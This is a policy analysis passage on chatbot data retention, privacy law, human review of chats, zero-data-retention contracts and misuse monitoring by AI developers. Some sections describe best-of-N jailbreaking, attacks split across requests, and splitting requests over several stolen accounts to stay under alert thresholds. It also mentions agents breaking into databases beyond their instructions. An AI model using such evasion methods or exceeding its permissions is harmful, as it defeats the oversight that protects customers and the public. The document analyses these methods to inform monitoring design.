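Developers differ on the legal basis for measuring quality. OpenAI groups the analysis of usage data for reliability and safety with providing the service, and bases it on the contract with the user. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) instead lists usage metrics under legitimate interests. The choice matters because Europeans have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, but not to processing that a contract requires.

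The same ambiguity affects who may read the lithium conversation. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support or troubleshoot, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Opting out of training blocks only the last of these. A check on medical accuracy could count as troubleshooting or as model improvement, depending on what the company does with the result.

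### The terms in late 2026

These are the main consumer terms. Business accounts have different ones.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | June to December 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
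| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days; no training | No training | 72 hours; no training |
| Copies for improving models | No fixed limit once de-identified | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat |
| Chats linked to misuse | No fixed limit | 2 years for text, 7 for filter scores | No fixed limit |

Deleting a chat does not always delete every copy. If a reviewer at Google has already seen a conversation, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even after the user clears their history. OpenAI makes a similar exception for chats it has already separated from the user's account. Companies also can't easily remove a conversation from a trained model. Anthropic tells users that turning off the training setting doesn't affect models it has already trained or training runs already in progress.

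A rating can override a user's other choices. If a user has turned off Gemini's "Keep activity" setting and then presses thumbs-down, Google receives up to the last 24 hours of their chats along with the rating, and trained staff review them. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Engineers need the conversation to see what went wrong, but this means that someone who reports a bad medical answer also has to hand over the medical details in the conversation.

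Defaults probably matter more than any of these limits, because most people never change them. Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary consumer chats only if users opted in. It then switched to using them unless users turned the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic accurately describes this as letting users choose, but it now trains on the chats of users who ignore the choice.

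### What the law requires

Under the GDPR, a company must state specific purposes when it collects data and must not later use the data for incompatible ones (*purpose limitation*). It may collect only what those purposes need (*minimisation*) and keep it only for a limited time. If the company relies on consent, users must give it freely and for a specific purpose, and must be able to withdraw it. If the company relies on legitimate interests, it must have a real and lawful interest and no less intrusive way of pursuing it. It must also show that users' interests don't outweigh its own, taking into account what users could reasonably expect.

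Vague notices can break these rules. On 3 July 2026 Italy's data protection authority ruled against the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. According to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*, the company had told users that it might use their data "to train and improve" its models, without distinguishing between first building a model and later refining it on people's conversations. Italian users could have concluded that the company was already training on their chats, when it had not yet begun. The authority also objected that the company named both consent and legitimate interests as the basis for a single purpose, personalised advertising. The objection makes sense, because the processing might continue under the other basis after a user withdrew consent.

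The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Companies can mostly do what their privacy notices disclose, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against any company that deceives people. The federal medical privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, health insurers and the firms that work for them, so it generally doesn't protect what someone types into a consumer chatbot. But California requires a company's use of personal data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and several states have laws on consumer health data. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions a separate policy, added in January 2026, for people in those states who connect outside health apps to Claude. The man with the bad back hasn't connected any, so that policy would not cover him.

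### Checking the answer about lithium

If the developer draws the lithium conversation in a random sample to measure how often its medical answers are wrong, purpose limitation is probably not the main obstacle. The user wanted a correct answer, and checking whether the company gives correct answers is close to that purpose, while training a model on his words is further from it.

Necessity is harder to show, because doctors could write test questions instead, which would expose no patient. But people who write test questions tend to put the relevant facts where the model will see them, whereas real patients often mention something as important as kidney disease only in passing. The company therefore has a fair case for using some real conversations. How many it needs depends on how rare the mistakes it wants to measure are. If about 10% of medical answers contain a mistake, a random sample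 of 900 answers is enough to estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. But if a dangerous mistake occurs once in 10,000 answers, a sample of that size has a 91% chance of containing none.

Data minimisation is limited when sensitive details are essential to a user's question. Software can remove a man's name, town and employer from a medical question, but it can't remove the references to lithium or his kidneys without changing the right answer.

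The GDPR also gives health data extra protection. It forbids processing them unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent or some kinds of medical research and public health work, which generally need a further law to support them. OpenAI's table of legal bases gives legitimate interests for improving its services, which is not one of the exceptions, and has no separate entry for health. Unless the man explicitly consented, the legal basis for this check looks weak. Using an automatic grader wouldn't solve the problem, because the law covers processing by software as well as reading by people.

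The company could ask users for permission to have a doctor check the model's answers. This would be the most straightforward solution legally, but the sample would no longer be random. Suppose 60% of users agree, and the model makes mistakes in 4% of their medical conversations and 9% of those of users who refuse, perhaps because people with stigmatised illnesses are more reluctant to share and also ask harder questions. The true error rate is 6%, but the company would measure 4%. It could reduce this bias by comparing the topics the two groups discuss, if it is allowed to look at the topics of people who refused.

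Companies sometimes leave users to protect their own sensitive information. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* advises people to be careful about sharing health records or medical information. If someone taking lithium followed that advice and didn't mention the drug, the chatbot might tell them that ibuprofen is fine, even though the two can interact dangerously.

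### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors can see whole conversations, and they rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. One aim is to reduce sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025.

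IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that, for each conversation, a contractor summarises what the user wanted and scores several possible replies from one to seven. The contractor also gets a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, which may include a location. Sharing this summary seems to conflict with data minimisation, but ChatGPT may have used the same information in its reply, and a reviewer who can't see it might mistake a well-judged remark for a strange one. That argument covers only the information that affected the reply, and a contractor would probably seldom need a location to judge tone.

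Contractors don't see usernames, and before they see the text, OpenAI runs it through software that removes names, addresses and similar details. OpenAI concedes that the software can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. In some of the chats, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential.

OpenAI would not have learned much about the lithium answer from the project. Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. A reviewer with no medical training could give a high score to a reply that is warm and concise but dangerous. Human review is therefore not necessarily a good check on quality, and users lose the same privacy whether or not the reviewer is qualified.

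404 Media asked OpenAI whether it had ever told users explicitly that contractors might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer directly, but after the article was published it pointed to a public page that gives improving model performance as a reason for human review. Users still may not have expected this, and the GDPR's balancing test depends partly on their expectations. One reviewer said users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Google is more direct, and warns Gemini users in its main privacy notice not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

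Anthropic confirmed that people also review Claude conversations to improve its models. It uses conversations this way only if the user's training setting is on, and it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* ("OpenAI pays contractors to read users' private ChatGPT conversations").

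Removing identifiers may not take such work outside European law. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* explains that the draft treats a contractor who follows a company's instructions as being in the same position as the company. If the company can still link the lithium conversation to the man's account, the text remains personal data for the contractor too, even if the contractor doesn't know who he is. For an independent recipient who couldn't identify him, the same text might be anonymous. Mondaq finds the distinction hard to follow, but it stops a company from escaping its duties just by outsourcing the work.

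### Trackers in the chat window

Retention terms describe what the developer does with a conversation, but other companies may receive parts of it while the user is still typing. For *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (2026), Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues searched nine chatbot services, including the Android apps that eight of them offer, for the advertising and analytics code common on ordinary websites. They analysed the software and watched how it behaved in use.

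Every service contained code from at least one advertising or tracking company, and the team counted 44 outside organisations in all. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps passed on web addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots from conversations. They often sent this material with a lasting identifier that could tie it to a particular user. Some trackers started only after the user accepted optional cookies, so refusing those cookies prevents some tracking.

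Sharing even a chat's title with a tracking company can harm the user. If a chatbot labels a user's chat "Ibuprofen with lithium", the company can guess that the user has bipolar disorder. Some services also gave conversations permanent web addresses that anyone with the link could open, so a tracking company that received the address could read the whole conversation. Sharing this data doesn't help the developer check whether its chatbot's answers are right, so it is the easiest data flow to cut.

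### The New York Times case

In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to preserve possible evidence.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of the API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their text. OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed. Its duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but in October it said it was still holding some user data from April to September at the publishers' insistence. A small legal and security team could open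 these records, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

In a separate dispute in the same litigation, the publishers first asked OpenAI to hand over 120 million of the tens of billions of conversation logs it had kept, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample for the publishers' works and hand over only the matches. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

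Wang reasoned that conversations without copied text also mattered because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers' work. Similarly, a developer estimating a failure rate needs ordinary conversations as well as failed ones.

Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected those interests well enough. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. His reasoning about safeguards is fairly persuasive for a typical chat, but less so for one with unusual details, because AI agents can now easily trace some de-identified interviews to their speakers. The fact that users submitted their chats voluntarily proves little about how much privacy they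 expected, since people also speak to their doctors voluntarily and expect confidentiality.

In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding its ability to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI replied in August that it had not broken the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

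OpenAI's standard terms had always made an exception for legal obligations, so the court order didn't break its promise to delete chats within 30 days, but it did show how little control the company has over that exception. A court can make a developer keep a stored log longer than the user wanted and show it to people neither the user nor the developer chose. Only customers whose text OpenAI had never stored were completely protected.

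### How much to keep

The best reason to keep more user data is that some harms come to light late. A family might discover in September that a relative followed bad medical advice in March, and want to know what a chatbot had told him. Engineers also need old conversations to trace faults that develop slowly, such as ChatGPT's growing tendency to mention goblins. Anthropic began to investigate the August 2025 faults in Claude weeks after they started, so a 72-hour limit like the one Gemini applies to temporary chats would have been far too short.

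Developers could partly address this by keeping graders' scores instead of the text, but checking for a kind of failure that nobody was looking for at the time requires the original text.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) argues more broadly that users' conversations make its models more accurate and safer. That may well be true, and the sycophancy work in Project Lily is a plausible example. But this argument only supports using some conversations from people who have agreed, not keeping everything or setting a default that relies on people not noticing it.

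One reason for developers to keep less data is that people tell chatbots sensitive things. In a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users, Tran, Lu and colleagues found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, more so than email. Nearly half had nonetheless discussed their health, and over a third their finances. Text that a company has deleted can't leak, and contractors and courts can't read it. People who learn that strangers may read their chats might also leave out facts needed for a useful answer, though the survey suggests that worry alone doesn't stop people from sharing sensitive information.

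However, deletion can protect the developer as well as the user. A company that erased everything after 30 days could truthfully say that it had no record of most of the harm its model had done. The publishers' complaint about missing logs is an example of the suspicion this creates, however the court rules on it.

A random sample would meet most of the need with a small share of the data. A service that sends a billion responses a day could keep one in 10,000, or 100,000 a day, for a year and delete the rest on the usual schedule. If a newly discovered failure had been occurring in ten of every 100,000 responses, the sample would contain about 300 examples from each month, enough to see when the failure began and whether it was becoming more common. Any one reply to the man with the bad back would have a 0.01% chance of being in the sample.

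The sample would almost never help the family find out what the chatbot told their relative in March. They would have to rely on the copy in his account, if he hadn't deleted it.

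## Customers' business secrets and the dispute over keeping logs

Companies that use AI have their own secrets to protect as well as their users' privacy. Suppose the insurer's programmers use a coding agent to maintain the software that sets its premiums. The model can work only on text it receives, so the agent sends the contents of the relevant files to the model's developer. Those files include the insurer's pricing formula, and a rival who saw it could tell which policyholders the insurer overcharges. A chip firm's prompts contain its designs, and a law firm's contain its clients' documents.

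If the developer stores these prompts, it gradually acquires a copy of the software. Say the pricing software has 1,000 files and one programmer's agent opens 60 of them a day, picked at random. After 22 working days, the share it has opened at least once is

$$1-(1-0.06)^{22} \approx 0.74$$

With five programmers, the share is 99.9%. The true figure would be lower because real programmers keep returning to the same files, but those may well be the files a rival would most like to see. In June 2026, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in the thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, similarly argued that keeping all of a coding agent's traffic basically means keeping the entire codebase.

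The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can usually share a secret with a supplier under a confidentiality agreement, but each supplier that stores a copy creates work and risk. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business may have to notify all of its own customers about the new supplier, rewrite contracts and meet its own rules on storage. In some industries, rules limit who may see legally privileged papers, non-public information or reports on drug safety.

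Some companies also fear that a developer will train models on their secrets. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026), citing The Information, reported that some large customers had limited which models their staff could use and for which tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that by default they don't train on the data of business customers with such contracts. But a developer can keep a prompt without training on it, as *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* (Business Standard) notes.

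### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the developer does not keep prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that under ZDR the company's staff cannot review the content, and that the company does not train on business data unless the customer opts in. OpenAI offers ZDR to eligible API customers but not on consumer ChatGPT plans.

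The promise covers only storage, so the developer's computers still process each prompt to answer it, and automatic filters still check it for misuse. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and the company keeps images that its filters flag as such so that people can review them. Some features also need stored data to work. According to OpenAI's documentation for programmers, features that are not eligible for ZDR may still store data for customers with ZDR. OpenAI and Anthropic also collect metadata, or data about how customers use the service, though Tom's Hardware found little information on what this includes.

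Within those limits, ZDR gives strong protection, as the New York Times case showed when the order to preserve conversations did not affect customers who had it. But a filter that keeps no record of requests can't connect one with the next.

### From the 30-day rule to Private Inference

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR on its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required all prompts and responses to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. The change affected only businesses that had ZDR, because Anthropic already stored everyone else's conversations.

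A small group of approved staff could read a stored conversation if automatic systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Their software prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they opened a conversation. Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. A later version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, widened the exception for safety investigations to cover anything the automatic systems had flagged. Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

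The same article says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models' reasoning with questions it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic's logging rule would have left those questions on the company's servers. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it too. It nevertheless called the rule "essential" for catching attacks spread over several requests.

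OpenAI took a different approach. On 19 August, about a week after that report, it previewed Private Safety Processing, which searches for misuse across related requests while the text stays on systems the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a second option, in which it stores the text in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys. In both versions, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the suspected misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, and that The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

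OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and promised a technical white paper that month. The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) ("OpenAI tests AI that protects corporate requests during processing"), but OpenAI does not appear to have published the paper by early December. OpenAI's documentation refers customers to a separate guide and says those who combine ZDR with the new system must set up their own storage. Outsiders still cannot check the central claim, that software can find these patterns without giving OpenAI's staff any way to read the text.

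In September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks. Businesses would still have to keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but could store them in their own cloud accounts. Until the system was ready, eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic was willing to go without these customers' logs for some months, soon after calling the logs essential. It may have reasoned that large, well-known firms posed little risk, but if so, the original rule was too broad.

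Anthropic released an early version on 23 November. The customer's cloud company runs the software, which will do "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored text, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. It is unclear whether a scan takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. If the software finds a problem, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic. The customer's alert includes details about the related conversations, which Anthropic can't open. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that Anthropic will not use the text to train models or classifiers. Customers need Anthropic's approval to use the system.

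Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed trial of Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while a model is processing them. It relies on confidential computing, the same kind of isolated hardware Google uses to analyse transcripts from its Recorder app. OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, the testers' names, a launch date or a price, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* ("The first step towards private intelligence for all").

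### Does the developer need to hold the logs?

The case for the June rule depends on four premises:

1. Some serious misuse becomes visible only across many requests.
2. To find it, someone must store the content of those requests.
3. The developer must be the one who stores it.
4. The developer's staff must be able to read it.

Both companies accept the first premise, and their examples are convincing. One of Anthropic's is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance that at least one will. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios and other reporters a subtler example. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, about remote access or what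 security tools can detect. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest a planned break-in.

These examples show that such attacks are possible, but they don't show how often stored logs would catch them. Neither company appears to have published how many attacks it found this way that checks on single requests had missed. Without that number, customers can't weigh the benefit of keeping logs against the risk to their secrets.

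The two examples have different implications for the second premise. A developer could catch best-of-N jailbreaking without storing any text, because an account that had 297 of its last 300 requests refused is suspicious whatever the requests contained. In Houze's example, the filters would refuse nothing, so the system has to keep a record of what the first conversation was about. It could store a short description instead of the full text, though a description such as "asked about flaws in the insurer's payment system" is itself sensitive. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) ("OpenAI adds an AI safety layer that detects misuse without keeping corporate data"), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research makes the general point that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

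If the full text is stored, investigators can search it again when they learn of a new kind of attack. Both of the newer systems therefore rely on the second premise and have someone keep the text. The 30-day period is harder to justify. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for storage over "a meaningful period of time" but never explains why that should be 30 days. Anthropic also hasn't said how long a span of stored traffic its software examines together. If the span were one week, an attacker could avoid detection by waiting eight days between steps.

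The newer systems do not depend on the third premise. Detection software needs access to the text, but the text can stay on a disk the customer owns. Even under the June rule, Anthropic did not always hold the text. When businesses used Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, those cloud companies kept the logs.

Customer storage protects businesses because the developer has no copy to lose in a break-in or use later for something else. But the developer's software must still decrypt and read the text, wherever it is stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* observes that "our employees can't see it" and "our systems can't see it" are different promises. Customers must also trust that the software sends back only what the developer says it does, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit when the article appeared.

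The newer systems are not based on the fourth premise either, although Anthropic still thinks a human reader helps by confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms. Its regulated customers replied that their own staff should do the reading, since they already have the training and clearance. According to Gogia's summary of the August dispute, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the developer to keep the alert and leave the case records with the customer. By November, Anthropic had mostly adopted OpenAI's position.

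| | Ordinary ZDR | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The developer does not | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Does not apply | Eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
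| What software scans | Each request separately | Requests from up to 30 days | Related requests, over an unstated period | A "rolling window" of unstated length |
| What the developer learns from a flag | The type of activity | The flagged text, if staff review it | Category and severity | That there is an alert, without the text |
| Who can review the text | The customer, if it kept a copy | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer | The customer |

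The last column applies to a customer who has chosen all three protections that Anthropic offers separately: customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review.

Even under ordinary ZDR, the developer's computers can read a prompt while they process it. Private Inference would prevent this by using protected hardware. In a 2026 conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argued that such hardware can strengthen both safety and privacy. That is plausible if the misuse filters also run inside the protected hardware. But customers would still have to trust the hardware's maker and the filters, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* said of similar services from Apple, Google and Meta.

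### Hard cases

Serious misuse by business customers is probably rare, so most alerts could be false, as with graders for rare failures. Many alerts would then concern an innocent company, perhaps a security firm testing its own software. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could read the firm's conversations and clear it. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI sees a category and a severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

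The firm can appeal by sending OpenAI the relevant text, but this gives up the secrecy it chose the system to protect. A law firm may be unable to send the text without its client's permission. In August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives. A sensible rule would suspend an account on an unexamined alert only when the suspected harm is severe and immediate, and otherwise give the customer time to investigate.

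Suppose a thief steals the insurer's API key, the code that identifies its requests, and uses it to plan attacks on other companies. Help Net Security explains that such requests can look ordinary one at a time and become suspicious only when compared with the account's normal traffic. The newer systems suit this case well because the insurer wants to stop the thief and knows things that Anthropic's reviewers would not, such as whether any of its programmers were working at three in the morning.

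But someone at the insurer has to be on duty to read the alert. A bank may have a security team working all night, while a small software firm may not see the message until Monday. The thief may also have broken into the insurer's cloud account that holds the logs and could then delete them. A copy kept by the developer would survive.

The newer systems are weakest when the customer is a company that uses the model for crime. The detailed alert goes to the criminals, who can then change their methods and who also control the stored text. The developer learns enough to close the account, but not enough to understand the attack, improve its filters or give the police much evidence. The June rule was clearly better in this case, because Anthropic could read and keep the text.

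The main protection is that developers choose who gets these terms. Major banks and hospitals are unlikely to be fronts for hackers. Any misuse there is more likely to come from a single employee, whom the company's own security staff are well placed to investigate. A shell company with a convincing website is a bigger worry, and that risk grows if developers extend the terms to thousands of smaller firms.

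Anthropic's September threat report, as summarised by Help Net Security, describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Suppose a similar attacker has API keys from five companies and needs to send 40 suspicious requests, and the software raises an alert after ten from any one customer. Sending all 40 through one account would trigger an alert, but spreading them evenly over the five accounts would not, because each would send only eight.

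Separate storage therefore makes it hard to connect the parts of an attack split between customers, the same problem that these systems solve for attacks split between requests. If each part set off an alert, the developer could notice five alerts of the same kind in one hour. It might also find a shared internet address in its metadata. But if every part looks harmless, someone has to compare the texts, which are stored in five places under five sets of keys. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to catch misuse across accounts, but neither explains whether this includes accounts that belong to different customers. Under the June rule, Anthropic could have compared the texts because it held them itself, which is the best remaining argument for central storage.

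### Measuring quality without the text

The dispute was mostly about misuse, but stored conversations can also show whether a model's answers are right. The June rule would not have helped Anthropic much with this, because the launch notice, quoted in the Hacker News thread, ruled out using the data to train new models or for "any non-safety-related purpose". Anthropic could have held 30 days of the insurer's prompts without being free to check whether the assistant had described the policies correctly. Moving the logs to the customer therefore takes away very little of the ability to measure quality that the rule had given Anthropic.

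Zero data retention (ZDR) had already caused most of the loss of monitoring data. For these customers, a developer can still count requests, technical errors and delays, but not wrong answers. Consumer chats can't fill the gap, because a bank's work differs from what people ask at home. OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates left out business accounts and API traffic, so they don't cover some of the work in which mistakes are most expensive.

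The newer systems could give developers some idea of how often agents exceed their instructions. Anthropic's software looks for agents that, for example, exploit a security flaw to get into an internal database without permission. A developer could compare alerts per million tasks before and after a new release. But false alarms would distort the comparison, as they do with graders, unless customers reported which alerts they had confirmed.

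The same setup could, in principle, measure quality directly. A developer's software could run in the insurer's cloud account, compare the assistant's answers about coverage with what claims staff later decided, and send back only a total, such as 212 wrong answers out of 10,000. The insurer's staff could check a sample of cases. This would measure quality better than the developer's own logs could, because the insurer has the outcomes as well as the text.

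Neither company has announced anything of this kind. Customers agreed to scans for misuse, but many would want something in return for helping a supplier improve a product it also sells to their rivals. An error count can also be a business secret, since the insurer would not want the public to know that its assistant misinforms one policyholder in fifty.

Developers can still learn from customers who choose to send examples. Anthropic used conversations that users had submitted or posted to help trace the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. But a bank may forbid its programmers to share their conversations.

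## When the developer does not control the operating conditions

A developer does not decide what customers build around its model, even if it could read all their logs. Operating conditions are everything around a model in use, including its instructions, tools and data, the hardware it runs on, the people who use it and the work they do with its output. Suppose two insurers rent the same model to answer questions about burst pipes. One attaches the current policy to each question and has a clerk check every answer that denies cover. The other attaches last year's policy and sends the answers straight to customers. The second insurer will mislead far more people, even though both use the same model.

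An accuracy figure describes a model in a particular setting. Faults in the serving software also vary by setting. For example, the misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025 affected a much smaller share of traffic on Amazon Bedrock than on Anthropic's own API.

### One test in two hospitals

Imagine software that flags hospital patients who may have a dangerous infection. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone, is 90%. If a share $\pi$ of all patients is ill, then

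$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

At a hospital where 10% of patients are ill, the software flags 80 of the 100 ill patients in every 1,000. It also flags 90 of the other 900, so 80 of its 170 alarms, or 47%, are right. At a hospital where 2% are ill, it flags 16 of the 20 ill patients in every 1,000 and 98 of the other 980, so only 14% of its alarms are right.

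Nurses at the second hospital must answer about seven alarms to find one ill patient, compared with two at the first. If they begin to ignore the alarms, patients there will benefit even less, and testing the software alone would not reveal this problem.

Real hospitals differ more than this because sensitivity and specificity also vary between them. Price (2026) explains in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that medical AI typically performs worse on patients unlike those in its training data, and that a small hospital may lack the staff to act on a recommendation that suits a large one. Performance also changes over time. When the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020, models that predict sepsis became much less accurate because hospitals were treating different patients.

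Price also cites a study of problems with AI devices that people had reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Most reports concerned technical faults, but problems with how people used the software were four times as likely to harm a patient. A developer that watches only for technical faults would miss many of the problems most likely to harm patients.

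### From the developer's app to a downloaded model

How much a developer can see and control depends largely on how customers get the model.

| How customers get the model | What the developer can record | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Conversations, ratings and clicks | The model, its instructions and the interface | The whole service |
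| The developer's API | Prompts and responses, unless the contract forbids storing them | The model and its filters | Access, for one customer or all |
| A cloud reseller | Usually no text, only the usage figures the cloud company shares | New versions, which the cloud company installs | Future supply, within the terms of its contract |
| The customer's own servers, under licence | Whatever the customer agrees to send | Updates, which the customer may refuse | The licence, though the copy may keep running |
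| Open weights | Downloads from official pages, and public reports | Later versions only | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

With its own app, a developer can change almost everything except the user. It can run A/B tests and restore an old version within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But it may not know what kind of work people are using the app for. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that employees with an approved AI tool sometimes use personal accounts instead. A nurse who pastes a discharge letter into her own chatbot account looks like any other consumer to the developer, and the hospital doesn't know she used AI.

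A developer that offers its model through an API receives the prompts but sees the rest of the product only indirectly, so it can't tell whether a clerk checks the answers. It can cut off a customer that misuses the model, but retiring a version forces all deployers that relied on it to test their products again.

When a cloud company resells an AI system, it runs the system on its own servers, which can have their own faults. If answers get worse on only one cloud, the developer may need that company's engineers to find out why. When a customer runs the system on its own servers, the developer needs the customer's consent even to receive error reports. Some of these servers are air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to outside networks, and workshop participants asked how anyone could monitor a system there. As a partial solution, the customer could test the system with the same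 questions every week and send the developer only the score, though a fixed test misses problems that its questions don't cover.

A deployer can gain some of the control that the developer loses. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep the same version for years, so no update can break its product without warning. It can also store every input and output without asking anyone, though it may not have the staff to use them.

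### Tracing open weights

Users can remove any conditions that a developer attaches to an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can use and modify such models without the developer's oversight. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous abilities before release, but others have reversed this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Altered open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

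Watermarks give the developer some evidence of where its model's output ends up. In one design for text, the software uses a secret key to split the model's vocabulary in half at each step, then slightly favours tokens from one half. In 200 tokens of text without the watermark, about 100 would come from the favoured halves. If 130 of them do, the text almost certainly carries the watermark, because chance would produce that many in fewer than one text in 10,000.

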